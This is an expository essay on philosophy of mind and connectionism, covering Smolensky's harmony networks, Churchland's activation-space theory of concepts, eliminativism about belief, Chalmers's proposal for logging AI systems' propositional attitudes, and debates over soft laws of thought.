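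The network has no such sequence built in, and all its unknown features start with random values. But when the designers averaged the features over the 30 runs, the values settled in the same order, with total resistance and current almost together, then the first voltage, then the second. Smolensky's explanation was that the given features stay fixed while the others fluctuate, so atoms that agree with the given features are active more consistently than the rest. The quantities those atoms connect to the given features therefore stop fluctuating first, and then influence their own neighbours much as the given features do. He also tracked how quickly disorder fell with temperature, a measure physicists use to detect freezing, and it peaked at about the time the first two quantities settled.

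The network does not apply the four rules one after another, though an observer who saw only this order could easily conclude that it did. Its hundreds of small decisions overlap, and each depends on every active atom connected to the unit. The evidence for the order is limited because it comes from averages for one question about one circuit.

### Contradictory questions, missing information and time pressure

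If the network's inputs are set to show both resistances going up and the total going down, no state can satisfy all five equations, because the inputs violate the one for total resistance. The other four can still hold, for example if the current and all the voltages go up. The highest possible harmony is therefore 1.0, and with slow cooling the network settles on an answer that reaches it. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that applied its rules without safeguards could deduce anything from the same inputs.

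When information is missing, several answers share the highest harmony, and the network settles on one of them, which varies from run to run. In the six-atom example, if resistance goes up and current goes down, the voltage could rise or fall, and each answer has a probability of 50% at every temperature. Riley and Smolensky counted this as a strength, because a production system stops when no rule's condition is met. It is only partly a strength, because a careful physicist would say that the question has no single answer, which one run of the network does not show.

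With less time, the network must cool faster, so it is more likely to stop on a lower peak. Smolensky wrote that performance gets worse gradually rather than collapsing. The theory makes this plausible, but Riley and Smolensky said they still had to assess how performance depended on the schedules for T and κ. They also had not tested the model against human experts. They were looking into experiments with very short response times, which might prevent people from consciously using the circuit laws.

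They accepted that production systems can behave this way too, since such systems are universal computers and people can program them to do anything a computer can do. A classicist can give rules numerical strengths, as Anderson did, or let them apply when their conditions are only partly met. Smolensky replied that somebody has to add each of these softenings by hand, while in the network they all follow from the way it computes. His argument is about which theory is simpler, and it leaves open whether the mind contains softened rules.

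### Competence as an ideal limit

The linguist Noam Chomsky contrasted a speaker's competence with performance, which includes slips and hesitations. The circuit model gives this contrast a precise meaning. In the ideal case, where a question has one correct answer and the network has unlimited time, the circuit laws describe the network's answers exactly, so they are a theory of its competence. Its performance follows the formula for updating a unit, in which the circuit laws do not appear.

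Smolensky described the relation using a landscape in which each point is a state of the network and its height is that state's harmony. The circuit laws describe where the highest peaks are. A run of the network is a random search for one of them, and the fixed features confine the search to part of the landscape. Someone who knows only the laws can predict where a perfect search ends, but not how long the search takes or which mistakes are likely if it stops early. Smolensky noted a similar division in astronomy, where Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of the planets' orbits, while Newton's laws of motion and gravity describe how the planets come to move that way.

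On a classical account, when a speaker who knows a rule makes a mistake, something such as a lapse of memory has usually interfered with applying the rule. In the circuit model, the same process produced the 28 correct answers and the two wrong ones. That process never applied the circuit laws, so the two errors did not come from interference with them.

### Rooms without stored schemas

In psychology, a schema is knowledge about a typical thing or situation, including default assumptions about details that nobody has mentioned. A schema for kitchens might include the assumption that a kitchen has an oven. Symbolic programs stored schemas as data structures with slots to fill. Rumelhart and colleagues tried to get the same effects without storing any schemas, using the room network that McCarthy criticised.

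They asked two people to imagine offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, and to say which of forty descriptions, such as "sofa" or "very small", applied to each. This produced descriptions of 80 rooms. The weight between two features was the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator was the proportion of rooms with both features times the proportion with neither, and the denominator was the proportion with only the first times the proportion with only the second. If 20% of rooms had both an oven and a refrigerator, 70% had neither, 5% had only an oven and 5% had only a refrigerator, the weight would be ln(0.14/0.0025), or about 4. For two unrelated features, it would be 0.

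This network has no unit that stands for "bathroom", but its landscape has peaks for a typical bathroom and for each of the other kinds of room. A bathroom without a bathtub is distinctly lower than the bathroom peak. Near a peak, the network fills in missing details as a schema would. The default value of one feature also depends on the others, which programmers had found hard to build into stored schemas. Smolensky called the schemas informal, approximate and perhaps only metaphorical descriptions of what the network does.

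Smolensky had also worked out a case in which such a higher-level description is exact. Suppose that every atom in a harmony network specifies either + for all the features or − for all of them. Treat the + atoms as one schema and the − atoms as another. The average activation of each group and the average value of the features are then enough to calculate the harmony exactly. Real kitchens differ, however, so the atoms that record them specify slightly different features. A "kitchen" schema averages over these differences, and a harmony calculated from it is only approximately right. Smolensky could therefore attribute at least part of the inaccuracy to the fact that the higher-level description treats different atoms as identical.

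### What the designers put in

The circuit model illustrates the exactness claim well. Ohm's law describes the network's answers perfectly only in an ideal limit, and the theory explains why.

It is less clear that the network contains no rules. In 1984, Riley and Smolensky themselves called the 65 atoms rules. Each one records a legal combination, such as "current down, first voltage down, first resistance the same", in terms an electrician would use. The network lacks the general statement that voltage equals current times resistance for any resistor. Riley and Smolensky regarded this as a grave disadvantage. Without variables, the model works for only one circuit, and even there it needs a separate copy of Ohm's law for each resistor and another for the whole circuit. A classicist could fairly say that they had replaced a short rule with a long list of its instances.

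The feature units in this model stand for ordinary concepts such as "the current changes", whereas under hypothesis 8b a unit stands for something finer. Ordinary concepts are therefore enough to state an exact law, provided that the law may include probabilities. "If resistance and current go up, voltage goes down with a probability of 0.8%" is an exact statement about the six-atom network at T = 0.1. The model supports the exactness claim only for rules without probabilities. To exclude probabilistic rules too, Smolensky would need concepts whose patterns vary with context, as in his coffee example.

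The designers built Ohm's law into the circuit network. They chose the features, worked out which combinations the equations allow, and made an atom for each, so it isn't surprising that the highest peaks obey the law. The room network comes closer to learning, because its weights summarise people's descriptions of rooms and nobody wrote a rule about bathrooms. But its designers chose the forty features, calculated the weights directly instead of training the network, and slightly altered the data to bring out certain points.

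Harmony theory included a learning procedure. An atom's strength increases each time its pattern appears in the environment and decreases each time the pattern appears while the network is running without input. The strengths stop changing when the pattern appears equally often in both conditions. Smolensky proved that this procedure finds the right strengths for a fixed set of patterns over features that the environment supplies. He had no such proof for a network that must also develop its own features. He expected physics students to gradually acquire something like the circuit model with experience, solving larger parts of a problem in a single cooling. He had not yet tested this in a simulation.

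## Why did the Churchlands think that knowledge is not made of sentences?

The philosopher Paul Churchland based his account on networks that had developed their own features through training, unlike Smolensky's circuit and room models. Smolensky had still given sentences a role in science, but Churchland thought that even a scientist's understanding of a theory consists of connection strengths.

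His book *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) sets out this view. Laakso, Cottrell and Keeley (2012), in *Churchland on Connectionism*, describe a pattern that runs through his work. He first argues that the leading theories in some field take propositions (the things that sentences state) and logical inferences as their basic objects, and that this assumption causes many of their difficulties. He then offers a replacement based on networks. In the theory of knowledge, his target was the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. According to McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, a review of the book, Churchland objected that this definition leaves out most skills and intuitions, and that it cannot connect an adult's knowledge with that of infants and other animals. Marcus (2001), in *The Algebraic Mind*, quotes a later statement of the same view, that the basic units of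 cognition have nothing "essential to do with sentences and propositions". (The Churchlands also expected neuroscience to discard the category of belief, much as chemists discarded phlogiston, a comparison that Chater (2000), in *Contrary Views*, discusses.)

### Mines and rocks

Churchland's main illustration was a network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained to tell the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description published with their data, reports 111 echoes from a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, and 97 from a roughly cylindrical rock. Each echo was a list of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the energy in each frequency band. The network had 60 input units, up to 24 hidden units in a single layer, and two output units, one for "mine" and one for "rock". Backpropagation adjusted the weights over 300 passes through the training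 echoes.

In the first series of experiments, Gorman and Sejnowski divided the echoes at random into 13 groups of 16, trained the network on twelve groups and tested it on the other, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. Some divisions gave poor results, presumably because the test echoes came from angles that were rare in the training set. For the second series, they sorted similar echoes into clusters and split every cluster between a training set and a test set of 104 echoes each. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on test echoes.

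| Hidden units | Weights | Random division | Balanced division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 77.1 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 124 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 186 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 372 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 744 | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 1,488 | 84.5 | 89.2 |

Someone who always answered "mine" would be right 53% of the time. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97% on samples of 100 echoes, though they may have used information in the raw sound that isn't in the 60 numbers.

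Churchland treats the activations of twelve hidden units as coordinates, so every echo is a point in a twelve-dimensional activation space. Training changes the weights until mine echoes mostly fall in one region and rock echoes in another. Each region contains a prototype, the pattern that a typical mine or rock produces, and less typical echoes land further from it. McCauley quotes Churchland's general claim that a trained network has found "a set of dimensions, an abstract space" in which typical examples of a category produce a characteristic profile. On this view, having the concept of a mine is having such a region. Nobody gave the network a definition of a mine, and it contains no sentence about mines.

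This supports the storage claim, but as with the exclusive-or network, a rule that is stored nowhere may still be easy to state. Suppose a network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, with the mine prototype at (0.9, 0.2) and the rock prototype at (0.1, 0.6), and it answers with the nearer one. Setting the two distances equal and simplifying gives the border between the regions:

> The answer is "mine" if 2 × h1 − h2 is greater than 0.6.

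An echo at (0.7, 0.3) gives 1.1, so it counts as a mine. The rule is short and has no exceptions. The real network has a similar rule, if its more active output unit gives the answer. Each output unit adds up weighted hidden activations, so the border between the two answers is always flat. With twelve hidden units, the rule needs twelve coefficients and a threshold.

The difficulty is that the rule mentions h1 and h2, and a sonar operator has no words for whatever these units detect. The exactness claim concerns ordinary concepts, so it still holds if the hidden features have no ordinary names, but the example does not show that they have none. The example does count against the impossibility claim, at least if what the network represents is a position in activation space.

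The learned space also mattered less on this task than Churchland's use of it suggests. A weighted sum of the 60 energies, with no hidden units, classified 77.1% of the echoes correctly when they were divided randomly. Gorman and Sejnowski also tried giving each new echo the label of the most similar stored one, which scored 82.7%. This method stores its examples as an explicit list and needs no trained weights or new dimensions. The balanced division gives better evidence that hidden units help, since adding twelve raised the score by 17 points.

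### Theories, concepts and explanations

Churchland held that a person's theory of the world is the full set of weights in their brain, and that learning is a path through the space of possible sets of weights. He used "theory" broadly, to include the knowledge that shapes perception as well as what physicists write down. Because even the first layers of processing after the sense organs transform signals according to their weights, he concluded that no observation is free of theory.

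If a theory is a set of weights, no two people ever hold the same theory, because no two brains have the same weights. Churchland recognised that people respond alike because their activation spaces are partitioned into similar regions, even where the underlying connections differ. He still gave priority to the weights, because two systems with nearly identical partitions can respond differently to something new and then learn different things from it. The partitions predict behaviour in the short term, but the weights are needed to predict how concepts will change. McCauley replied that an account of conceptual change could hardly do without the partitions, since Churchland himself called them the nearest thing in the brain to a conceptual framework.

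Churchland's best argument for the exactness claim is that if two networks draw the same conceptual distinctions today but different ones after the same lesson, a description of today's concepts is incomplete in Smolensky's sense. It omits a fact about the network that makes a difference later. The argument does not show that the description is wrong about today's answers, and a classicist can say something similar about two computers that hold the same data but run different learning programs.

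On this account, explaining something means activating the right prototype. Churchland held that recognising a face, classifying an object and understanding why something happens are "essentially the same kind of computational achievement". McCauley's example is a biologist who recognises some squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA and thereby understands why they play no central role in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The account explains why understanding often arrives all at once. It also explains how so much can come with it, since a typical prototype in the brain, by Churchland's estimate, carries information on at least 100 million elements. If he was right, a sentence that spelled out one prototype in full would be far too long to use, which is the compactness claim. But a prototype with that many elements could still have a short description, because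 many of them may vary together or make no difference to what happens next.

Churchland thought that most scientific revolutions happen when scientists apply a prototype they already have to a new subject. This would explain how revolutions can occur even if learning consists of small changes to weights. When Christiaan Huygens proposed in the seventeenth century that light is a wave, he already had a prototype for waves from familiar cases such as sound. The context in which he thought about light had changed, so the same inputs activated a different region of his activation space. McCauley pointed out that Churchland left the hardest part unexplained, which is how Huygens came to supply that context and how a network separates the thing to be explained from the context around it.

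He also proposed an explanation for why scientists prefer simple and unified theories. He argued that a network with too many hidden units can handle each training example separately, without finding what the examples have in common, and so does badly on new ones. The sonar results offer little support for this. Going from 12 to 24 hidden units lowered accuracy on new examples by 0.2 percentage points on the random division and 1.2 on the balanced one, less than the typical variation between runs. The claim also isn't true in general, since many much larger networks could memorise their training examples and still do well on new ones.

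### The argument from brains

The philosopher Patricia Churchland had reached similar conclusions from neuroscience. In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) criticized what they called the sentence-logic model, which holds that having a thought means having a sentence in the head, and that thinking means doing something like logic on such sentences.

One argument is that neurons are too slow for the brain to work like a conventional program, which performs one operation after another. People can recognise an object or answer a simple true-or-false question in about half a second. Neurons need roughly 5 milliseconds for each step, which leaves time for about 100 steps, far too few for such a program. This is evidence against Smolensky's hypothesis 4a, that the mind interprets rules in sequence. But the brain could still apply rules in parallel, since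 a production system can in principle compare thousands of conditions with its memory at once.

Their evidence about memory is more directly relevant to the storage claim. A digital computer keeps data at addresses, separate from the processor. In the brain, the connections between the neurons that process information also seem to store it, and damage tends to degrade many memories a little instead of erasing individual memories. We would expect this if memories share connections, as the smells of the rose and the steak do in the earlier example.

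Another argument concerns animals and infants, who think without speaking. If adult humans think in inner sentences, then either animals and infants do too, for which Churchland and Sejnowski saw no evidence, or a wholly new form of thought appeared suddenly in human evolution. Fodor had accepted the first alternative, arguing that animals and infants must already have a language of thought to learn anything. The dilemma therefore gives classicists reason to produce evidence of an inner language, but it doesn't show that there is none.

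Churchland and Sejnowski compared the sentence-logic model to an old theory of reproduction. Some early biologists thought that sperm must already contain a tiny complete human, because they could not see how else an organised body could develop from an egg and sperm. The sperm does contain structure, in its DNA, but that structure looks nothing like a person. Similarly, orderly speech and reasoning need an organised cause, but that cause need not resemble a sentence. The analogy is persuasive support for the claim that knowledge is not stored as sentences. It suits any stronger claim less well, because DNA is a string of discrete elements that the cell's machinery translates according to a code.

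The Churchlands wrote that a network's dynamics might be rich enough to support logical relations between thoughts, and they left it to later research to find out how networks represent symbols, so they stopped short of the strongest claim. They also described their models as small parts of a larger system not yet worked out. Chater's review gives a reason for that caution. He argued that by 2000 cognitive science and neuroscience had succeeded with processes that need little general knowledge, such as early vision and motor control, but had made almost no progress on common-sense thought. Part of this complaint is now out of date, because language models answer common-sense questions using weights and activations. But they acquire that knowledge from enormous numbers of sentences, so they are poor evidence for the continuity between adult human thought and that of infants and animals, which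 the Churchlands wanted to explain.

### Can two networks have the same concept?

If a concept is a region of activation space, we need a way to tell when two people have the same concept. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in the 1990s that Churchland could not provide one. A position in a space means something only relative to its dimensions. If the dimensions are individual neurons, two brains have different dimensions, so it makes no sense to ask whether their points are close together. If two dimensions count as the same when they represent the same property, the theory already relies on sameness of meaning, which it was supposed to explain.

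Churchland and Sejnowski had seen a version of the problem in NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Copies trained from different random weights performed about equally well, but their individual hidden units responded very differently. But in every network they analysed, the patterns of hidden-unit activity for vowels clustered together, apart from those for consonants. The finer grouping of consonants varied more.

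Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell turned this kind of agreement into a measurement in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). Their method compares distances instead of positions. Present the same inputs to two networks, calculate the distance between every pair of hidden patterns within each network, and then correlate the two lists of distances. A small invented case shows why the number of units doesn't matter:

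| Input | Network A (two hidden units) | Network B (three hidden units) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 |
| Orange | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 |
| Blue | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 |

No unit in network A behaves like any unit in network B. Yet in both networks the distance is 0.3 between red and orange, 0.6 between red and blue, and 0.67 between orange and blue, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1.

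Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colours into categories from measurements of reflected light. They varied how the measurements were encoded and how many hidden units the networks had, but the networks arrived at similar sets of distances between activation patterns. Churchland welcomed the result as an answer to Fodor and Lepore. It does answer the objection about dimensions, because one can compare two activation spaces without first matching their units.

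Neuroscientists use the same idea, which they call representational similarity analysis. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a table of distances leaves out the roles of individual neurons, so researchers can use it to compare one animal with another, or a brain region with a layer of an artificial network.

### The same distances with a different meaning

Fodor and Lepore were not satisfied, because similar distances do not guarantee similar content. A third network could receive the sounds of a flute, a violin and a drum, and happen to produce the same hidden patterns as network A. The distances would be identical, but one network would represent colours and the other instruments. Laakso and Cottrell's method avoids such mismatches only because the experimenter presents the same inputs to both networks and so knows which patterns to pair. A pattern is then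 linked to red because red light caused it. Churchland could not easily rely on this link, since he had argued that causal relations do not settle what a term refers to.

He could reply that an activation space represents part of the world as a map does, because the distances within the space match the structure of that part. Churchland (2007), in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, treats the space of colour experiences as a map of the ways surfaces reflect light. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to networks with more varied settings to evaluate this kind of account. A map with many points fits fewer territories than a map with three, so a case like the example of the instruments becomes less likely as the number of concepts grows. It remains possible, however, and if a map matched two territories, the match would not determine which one it represented.

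Similar distances can mislead even when both systems receive the same inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory results from comparing primate visual systems with artificial networks may come from wrong inferences about mechanism. If two properties vary together in a set of images, a system that responds to one can produce similar distances to a system that responds to the other. Churchland and Sejnowski had described a similar problem with single units. A network that learned to calculate surface curvature from shading developed hidden units that responded best to bars and edges, like cells in the visual cortex that researchers had taken for edge detectors. Researchers could discover that the hidden units were helping to calculate curvature only by also looking at where the units' outputs went.

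Laakso and Cottrell compared tiny networks that all learned the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared large models trained only on images with models trained only on text. They gave pictures to the image models and the matching captions to the text models, then measured how much each item's nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with its nearest neighbours in the other. Agreement rose as the models became more capable, but the best score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether that was strong or weak agreement.

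In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between the vectors that different language models assign to texts, without telling it which vectors came from the same text. For many pairs of models, the translated vectors ended up close to the ones the second model assigned to those texts. The geometry of such models is therefore distinctive enough to show which patterns correspond, at least when both have learned from human writing. This helps Churchland against the charge that only an outside label connects two spaces. It doesn't fully answer Fodor and Lepore, since matching a pattern in one model to a pattern in another doesn't establish what either is about.

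The agreement is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the weights are the theory. Models with different weights, and even different numbers of units, share something that a list of either model's weights would not show. A table of distances is still far from a rule in ordinary concepts, but it describes what a network has learned without referring to any of its connections.

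## Do networks show that there are no beliefs and no laws of thought?

The Churchlands expected neuroscience to discard the category of belief, a view called eliminativism. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that discarding it would be justified if one kind of network turned out to be the right model of human memory. They thought it was too early to say whether it was. A critic of connectionism could accept their argument but reason that people plainly have beliefs, so such networks must be the wrong model of memory.

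### Beliefs that act one at a time

People explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Philosophers call states such as belief and desire propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that it is raining. Ramsey and colleagues treated folk psychology as a theory and held that it assumes propositional modularity, which means that each belief has a definite content, can be gained or lost separately, and can have an effect on one occasion and none on another.

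For instance, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Or a butler may tell Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to that conclusion, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether one or both did.

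Older models of memory fit this assumption. In a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, each stored proposition has its own node. A programmer can delete one node without disturbing the rest, and can check which nodes a search passed through.

### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A to classify sixteen simple propositions, ten true and six false. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs coded the subject and eight the predicate, so "dogs have fur" was coded as 11000011 00001111. They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

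The network needed its hidden units for much the same reason as the exclusive-or network did. Without them, it could only add a score for the subject to a score for the predicate. "Dogs have legs" is true and "fish have legs" is false, so dogs would have to score higher than fish. But "fish have fins" is true and "dogs have fins" is false, which requires the opposite. After training, Network A also judged correctly that cats have legs and that they don't have scales, though neither was among the sixteen propositions.

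Network A's knowledge consists of 68 weights and five biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's total input that acts as a threshold). Many of these numbers contribute to any one answer, and each number affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in some other judgement. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and in their view no identifiable part of Network B represented the extra proposition. They added that the networks that store the fact that dogs have fur may have no feature in common that could be described in connectionist terms and used in a scientific law.

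Their published codes are evidence against their claim in the case of the added proposition. The first two predicate inputs are on for "have eggs" and off for every other predicate. The eight weights from those inputs to the hidden units therefore contribute nothing when Network B judges any of the original sixteen propositions. A programmer could change four of these weights, one for each hidden unit, so that "fish have eggs" produces the same hidden pattern as "fish have legs". The network would then answer "false" to "fish have eggs" and keep its old answers to the other sixteen, much as Henry forgets only where the keys are.

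This separation is an accident of the coding. The same weights would affect any proposition about eggs, and none of the original sixteen propositions has an input that no other proposition uses. But Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden way of storing propositions separately would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to critics to show that one was likely. The widespread differences between the two networks are weak evidence against such storage, since two copies of Network A trained from different random starting weights would also differ throughout.

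Other critics doubted that such a network could store thousands of propositions, or learn one after being told it once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some also objected that a network that passes activation only from input to output is too weak to explain short-term memory. Objections of this kind do not refute the thesis of Ramsey and colleagues, because it is a conditional, and a conditional is not refuted when its "if" part is false.

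### Caloric or planets?

Beliefs might still exist even if nothing in the brain behaves as folk psychology expects. Nobody concluded that there were no planets when Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about them, although chemists did conclude that there was no phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general rule for telling such cases apart. One has to look for something in the new theory that could be the old thing under a new description, and they admitted that this is a judgement call.

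Stich's 1988 comment on Smolensky, *From connectionism to eliminativism*, had already made that judgement about mental symbols. He took Smolensky to mean that the exceptionless laws of thought exist only at the subconceptual level, while generalisations over concepts are rough and fail outside certain conditions. He preferred the comparison with caloric to Smolensky's comparison with classical mechanics because he thought symbols and weights were too different for one to be reduced to the other. If someone stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante, a symbolic program models the change by adding a "not" to a stored expression, whereas retraining a network to answer "no" readjusts weights throughout. Teaching a network about echidnas also readjusts weights throughout, without adding a new element that refers to echidnas.

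The comparison works only if nothing else in the network could serve as a symbol, and Smolensky's overlapping coffee patterns were a candidate. Stich later lost confidence in this style of argument. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he points out that even if folk psychology says many false things about beliefs, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs without a theory of what words refer to. If "belief" refers only to something that fits nearly everything people say about beliefs, eliminativism is too easy to establish, and most of the things science describes may not exist either. If it refers to whatever inner state people were vaguely trying to describe, eliminativism is almost impossible to establish, and phlogiston turns out to be oxygen. Stich came to think that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, so eliminativism is probably neither true nor false.

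Frances Egan pointed out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that quantum physics does not vindicate the everyday belief in solid, medium-sized objects, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables.

### Where a belief could be

Ramsey and colleagues considered two places where a network might hold a belief. The first was the pattern of activation over the hidden units. Each proposition produces its own pattern. "Dogs have fur", for example, produces activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12. They objected that a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, while a pattern lasts only as long as its input, and a network has only one pattern at a time.

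The second candidate was the network's disposition to produce the pattern when someone presents the proposition. A disposition lasts even when nothing triggers it, as a sugar cube stays soluble in a dry cupboard. But the same weights underlie all the dispositions, and Ramsey and colleagues could see no way for one to be active in an inference while another was inactive, so Clouseau's dispositions concerning the hotel and the train would always operate together.

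The philosopher Andy Clark replied that a belief can be a cause without being a separate part. If someone sees a car crash and phones for help, the belief that there was a crash caused the call because the person would not have phoned without it, whereas they would have phoned even without the belief that cats have fur. Stich answered by returning to the Clouseau example. Suppose the train belief led to Clouseau's conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, in which case the train belief was not the cause by Clark's test. A finer test would remove the train belief and also stop the hotel belief from taking over, but that requires a way to switch off one belief at a time.

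Others rejected the account of folk psychology that the argument assumes. The philosopher Radu Bogdan described folk psychology as a social practice of sharing information about other people, with no commitment to how the mind is built. If having a belief only means behaving in ways that make sense given that belief, as Daniel Dennett often seemed to hold, no discovery about a network's weights could show that people have no beliefs.

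### Chalmers's thought log

The question became practical once people wanted to know what AI systems believe and aim at. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) proposed that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system, which would use the facts about a network's computation to list its propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, an entry might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Listing only the network's concepts would not be enough, because "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" involve the same concepts.

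Chalmers places the attitudes where Ramsey and colleagues had looked for them, with currently active ones in the activations and long-standing ones in the weights. He thinks a connectionist system can have such attitudes even if its design isn't based on them.

He has some evidence for activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to tell from the network's activations which squares held which pieces. When they altered the activations so that a probe classified a square as white instead of black, the network's moves suited the altered board. Jiahai Feng and colleagues later recovered several propositions at once, such as that Greg lives in Italy, from a language model's activations after it was given a short description. One pattern can evidently encode several propositions, although Ramsey and colleagues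 were right that a network has one overall pattern at a time. Both results come from miniature worlds in which the researchers already knew the facts and chose in advance what to look for.

The evidence about long-standing beliefs is more mixed. Kevin Meng and colleagues changed one layer of a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its output then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. That resembles a change in a single belief. But a person with that belief would probably complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and the altered model did not.

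Chalmers would also like a log to show a system's reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped to produce it. This raises the same problem as the example of Clouseau's hotel and train, because a list of what a network represents does not show which item led to a conclusion. The Othello method of altering one item and watching the output is at least the right kind of test for that.

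He allows that "belief" may be too crude a category and that researchers may have to engineer better ones. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, accordingly credits these models with "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief as interpretivists such as Dennett define belief itself, except that Chalmers merely stipulates the definition. Ramsey and colleagues argued against something more demanding, so their argument does not apply to quasi-beliefs.

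### Laws with exceptions that nobody can list

Horgan and Tienson accept that people have beliefs but deny that thinking follows strict laws. According to Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, they hold that thinking uses structured representations, as Fodor's language of thought requires. They also hold that soft laws govern thinking, rather than tractable and nearly exceptionless rules over those representations.

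One example of a psychological law is that a person who wants a beer, and believes there is one in the refrigerator, will go to the refrigerator. A stroke or a falling aeroplane could stop her, but psychologists needn't worry about exceptions that come from outside psychology. Horgan and Tienson called a law quasi-exceptionless if it has no other exceptions. The beer law also has psychological exceptions, since she may not want to miss the conversation or spoil her diet, or she may believe that someone has wired a bomb to the door. Most cognitive scientists assumed that researchers would eventually build all such conditions into the law. In a soft law, some psychological exceptions always remain.

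Their main example was a basketball player deciding whether to pass or shoot. The decision can depend on the speed, position and current form of all ten players, the referees' positions, the time left, how the game is going "and on and on". They inferred that nobody could complete the list, even in principle. Aizawa remarks that they have only extrapolated differently from the usual way, and he is right that a very long list need not be endless.

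The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, had come to a related position by studying skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described five stages from novice to expert. A learner driver follows a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert sees what the situation calls for and does it. They had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him at about one a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. The brothers later argued that networks could respond to whole situations as experts do, often with hidden units that nobody could interpret as features. This goes further than Horgan and Tienson, who wanted structured representations. Kaplan's games are evidence against conscious calculation, but a classicist can still say that he was following rules unconsciously, as in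 Smolensky's hypothesis 4.

### The program that simulates the network

An obvious reply is that researchers simulate networks with programs on ordinary computers, and programs consist of rules. So if a network can think, then rules can produce thought.

Horgan and Tienson accepted that exact rules govern every unit. But they argued, much as Smolensky had about simulated networks, that these rules describe activations and do not obviously provide exact rules for what the network represents, such as beer or basketball. So far this is a good answer, and it would apply equally to a brain simulated atom by atom.

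They also saw a harder objection coming, which they called the syntactic argument. It resembles Dietrich and Fields's objection to Smolensky: the unit rules and a list of what each pattern represents should together yield rules over representations. Aizawa defended this argument with a network of two input and two output units:

| Input | Output | First interpretation of the input | Second interpretation |
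|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Do not flee | No dog | No dog |
| 01 | Flee | Dog on the right | No dog |
| 10 | Flee | Dog on the left | Dog |
| 11 | Flee | Dogs on both sides | Dog |

On the first interpretation, four exact rules, such as "if there is a dog on the right, flee", describe the network. He extended the method to larger networks, to units that behave randomly, and to hidden layers. In networks with hidden layers, one set of rules leads from the input representations to the hidden ones, and another leads from the hidden ones to the output.

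Horgan and Tienson replied that a single content can correspond to many patterns with different effects. Suppose training makes a network go into state C when given A and into an incompatible state D when given B. Given both, one trained copy may settle into C and another into D, so the contents A and B don't determine which state results. Aizawa answered that there is still a fact about what each copy does. That is true, but a psychological law is supposed to hold for people in general, and the two copies would need different laws.

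They could also appeal to the word "tractable", since they had said that a mere list of inputs and outputs doesn't count as a set of tractable rules. Aizawa pointed out that such a list is a legitimate computer program, which can be written in Pascal as a single CASE statement. John Heil asked him whether a finite task that would take longer than the history of the universe is tractable in any useful sense. It surely isn't, but this defence, like Guarini's, supports only the compactness claim.

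The second interpretation in the table gives Horgan and Tienson a better defence than tractability does. Under that interpretation, the patterns 00 and 01 both mean "no dog" but have different effects. Aizawa's method therefore produces the rule "if no dog is present, start fleeing or do not start fleeing". This rule has no exceptions because it excludes nothing, so it is hardly a law that governs the network. Aizawa could assign probabilities to the two outcomes, but they would depend on how often each pattern occurs, which neither the unit rules nor the list of meanings determines.

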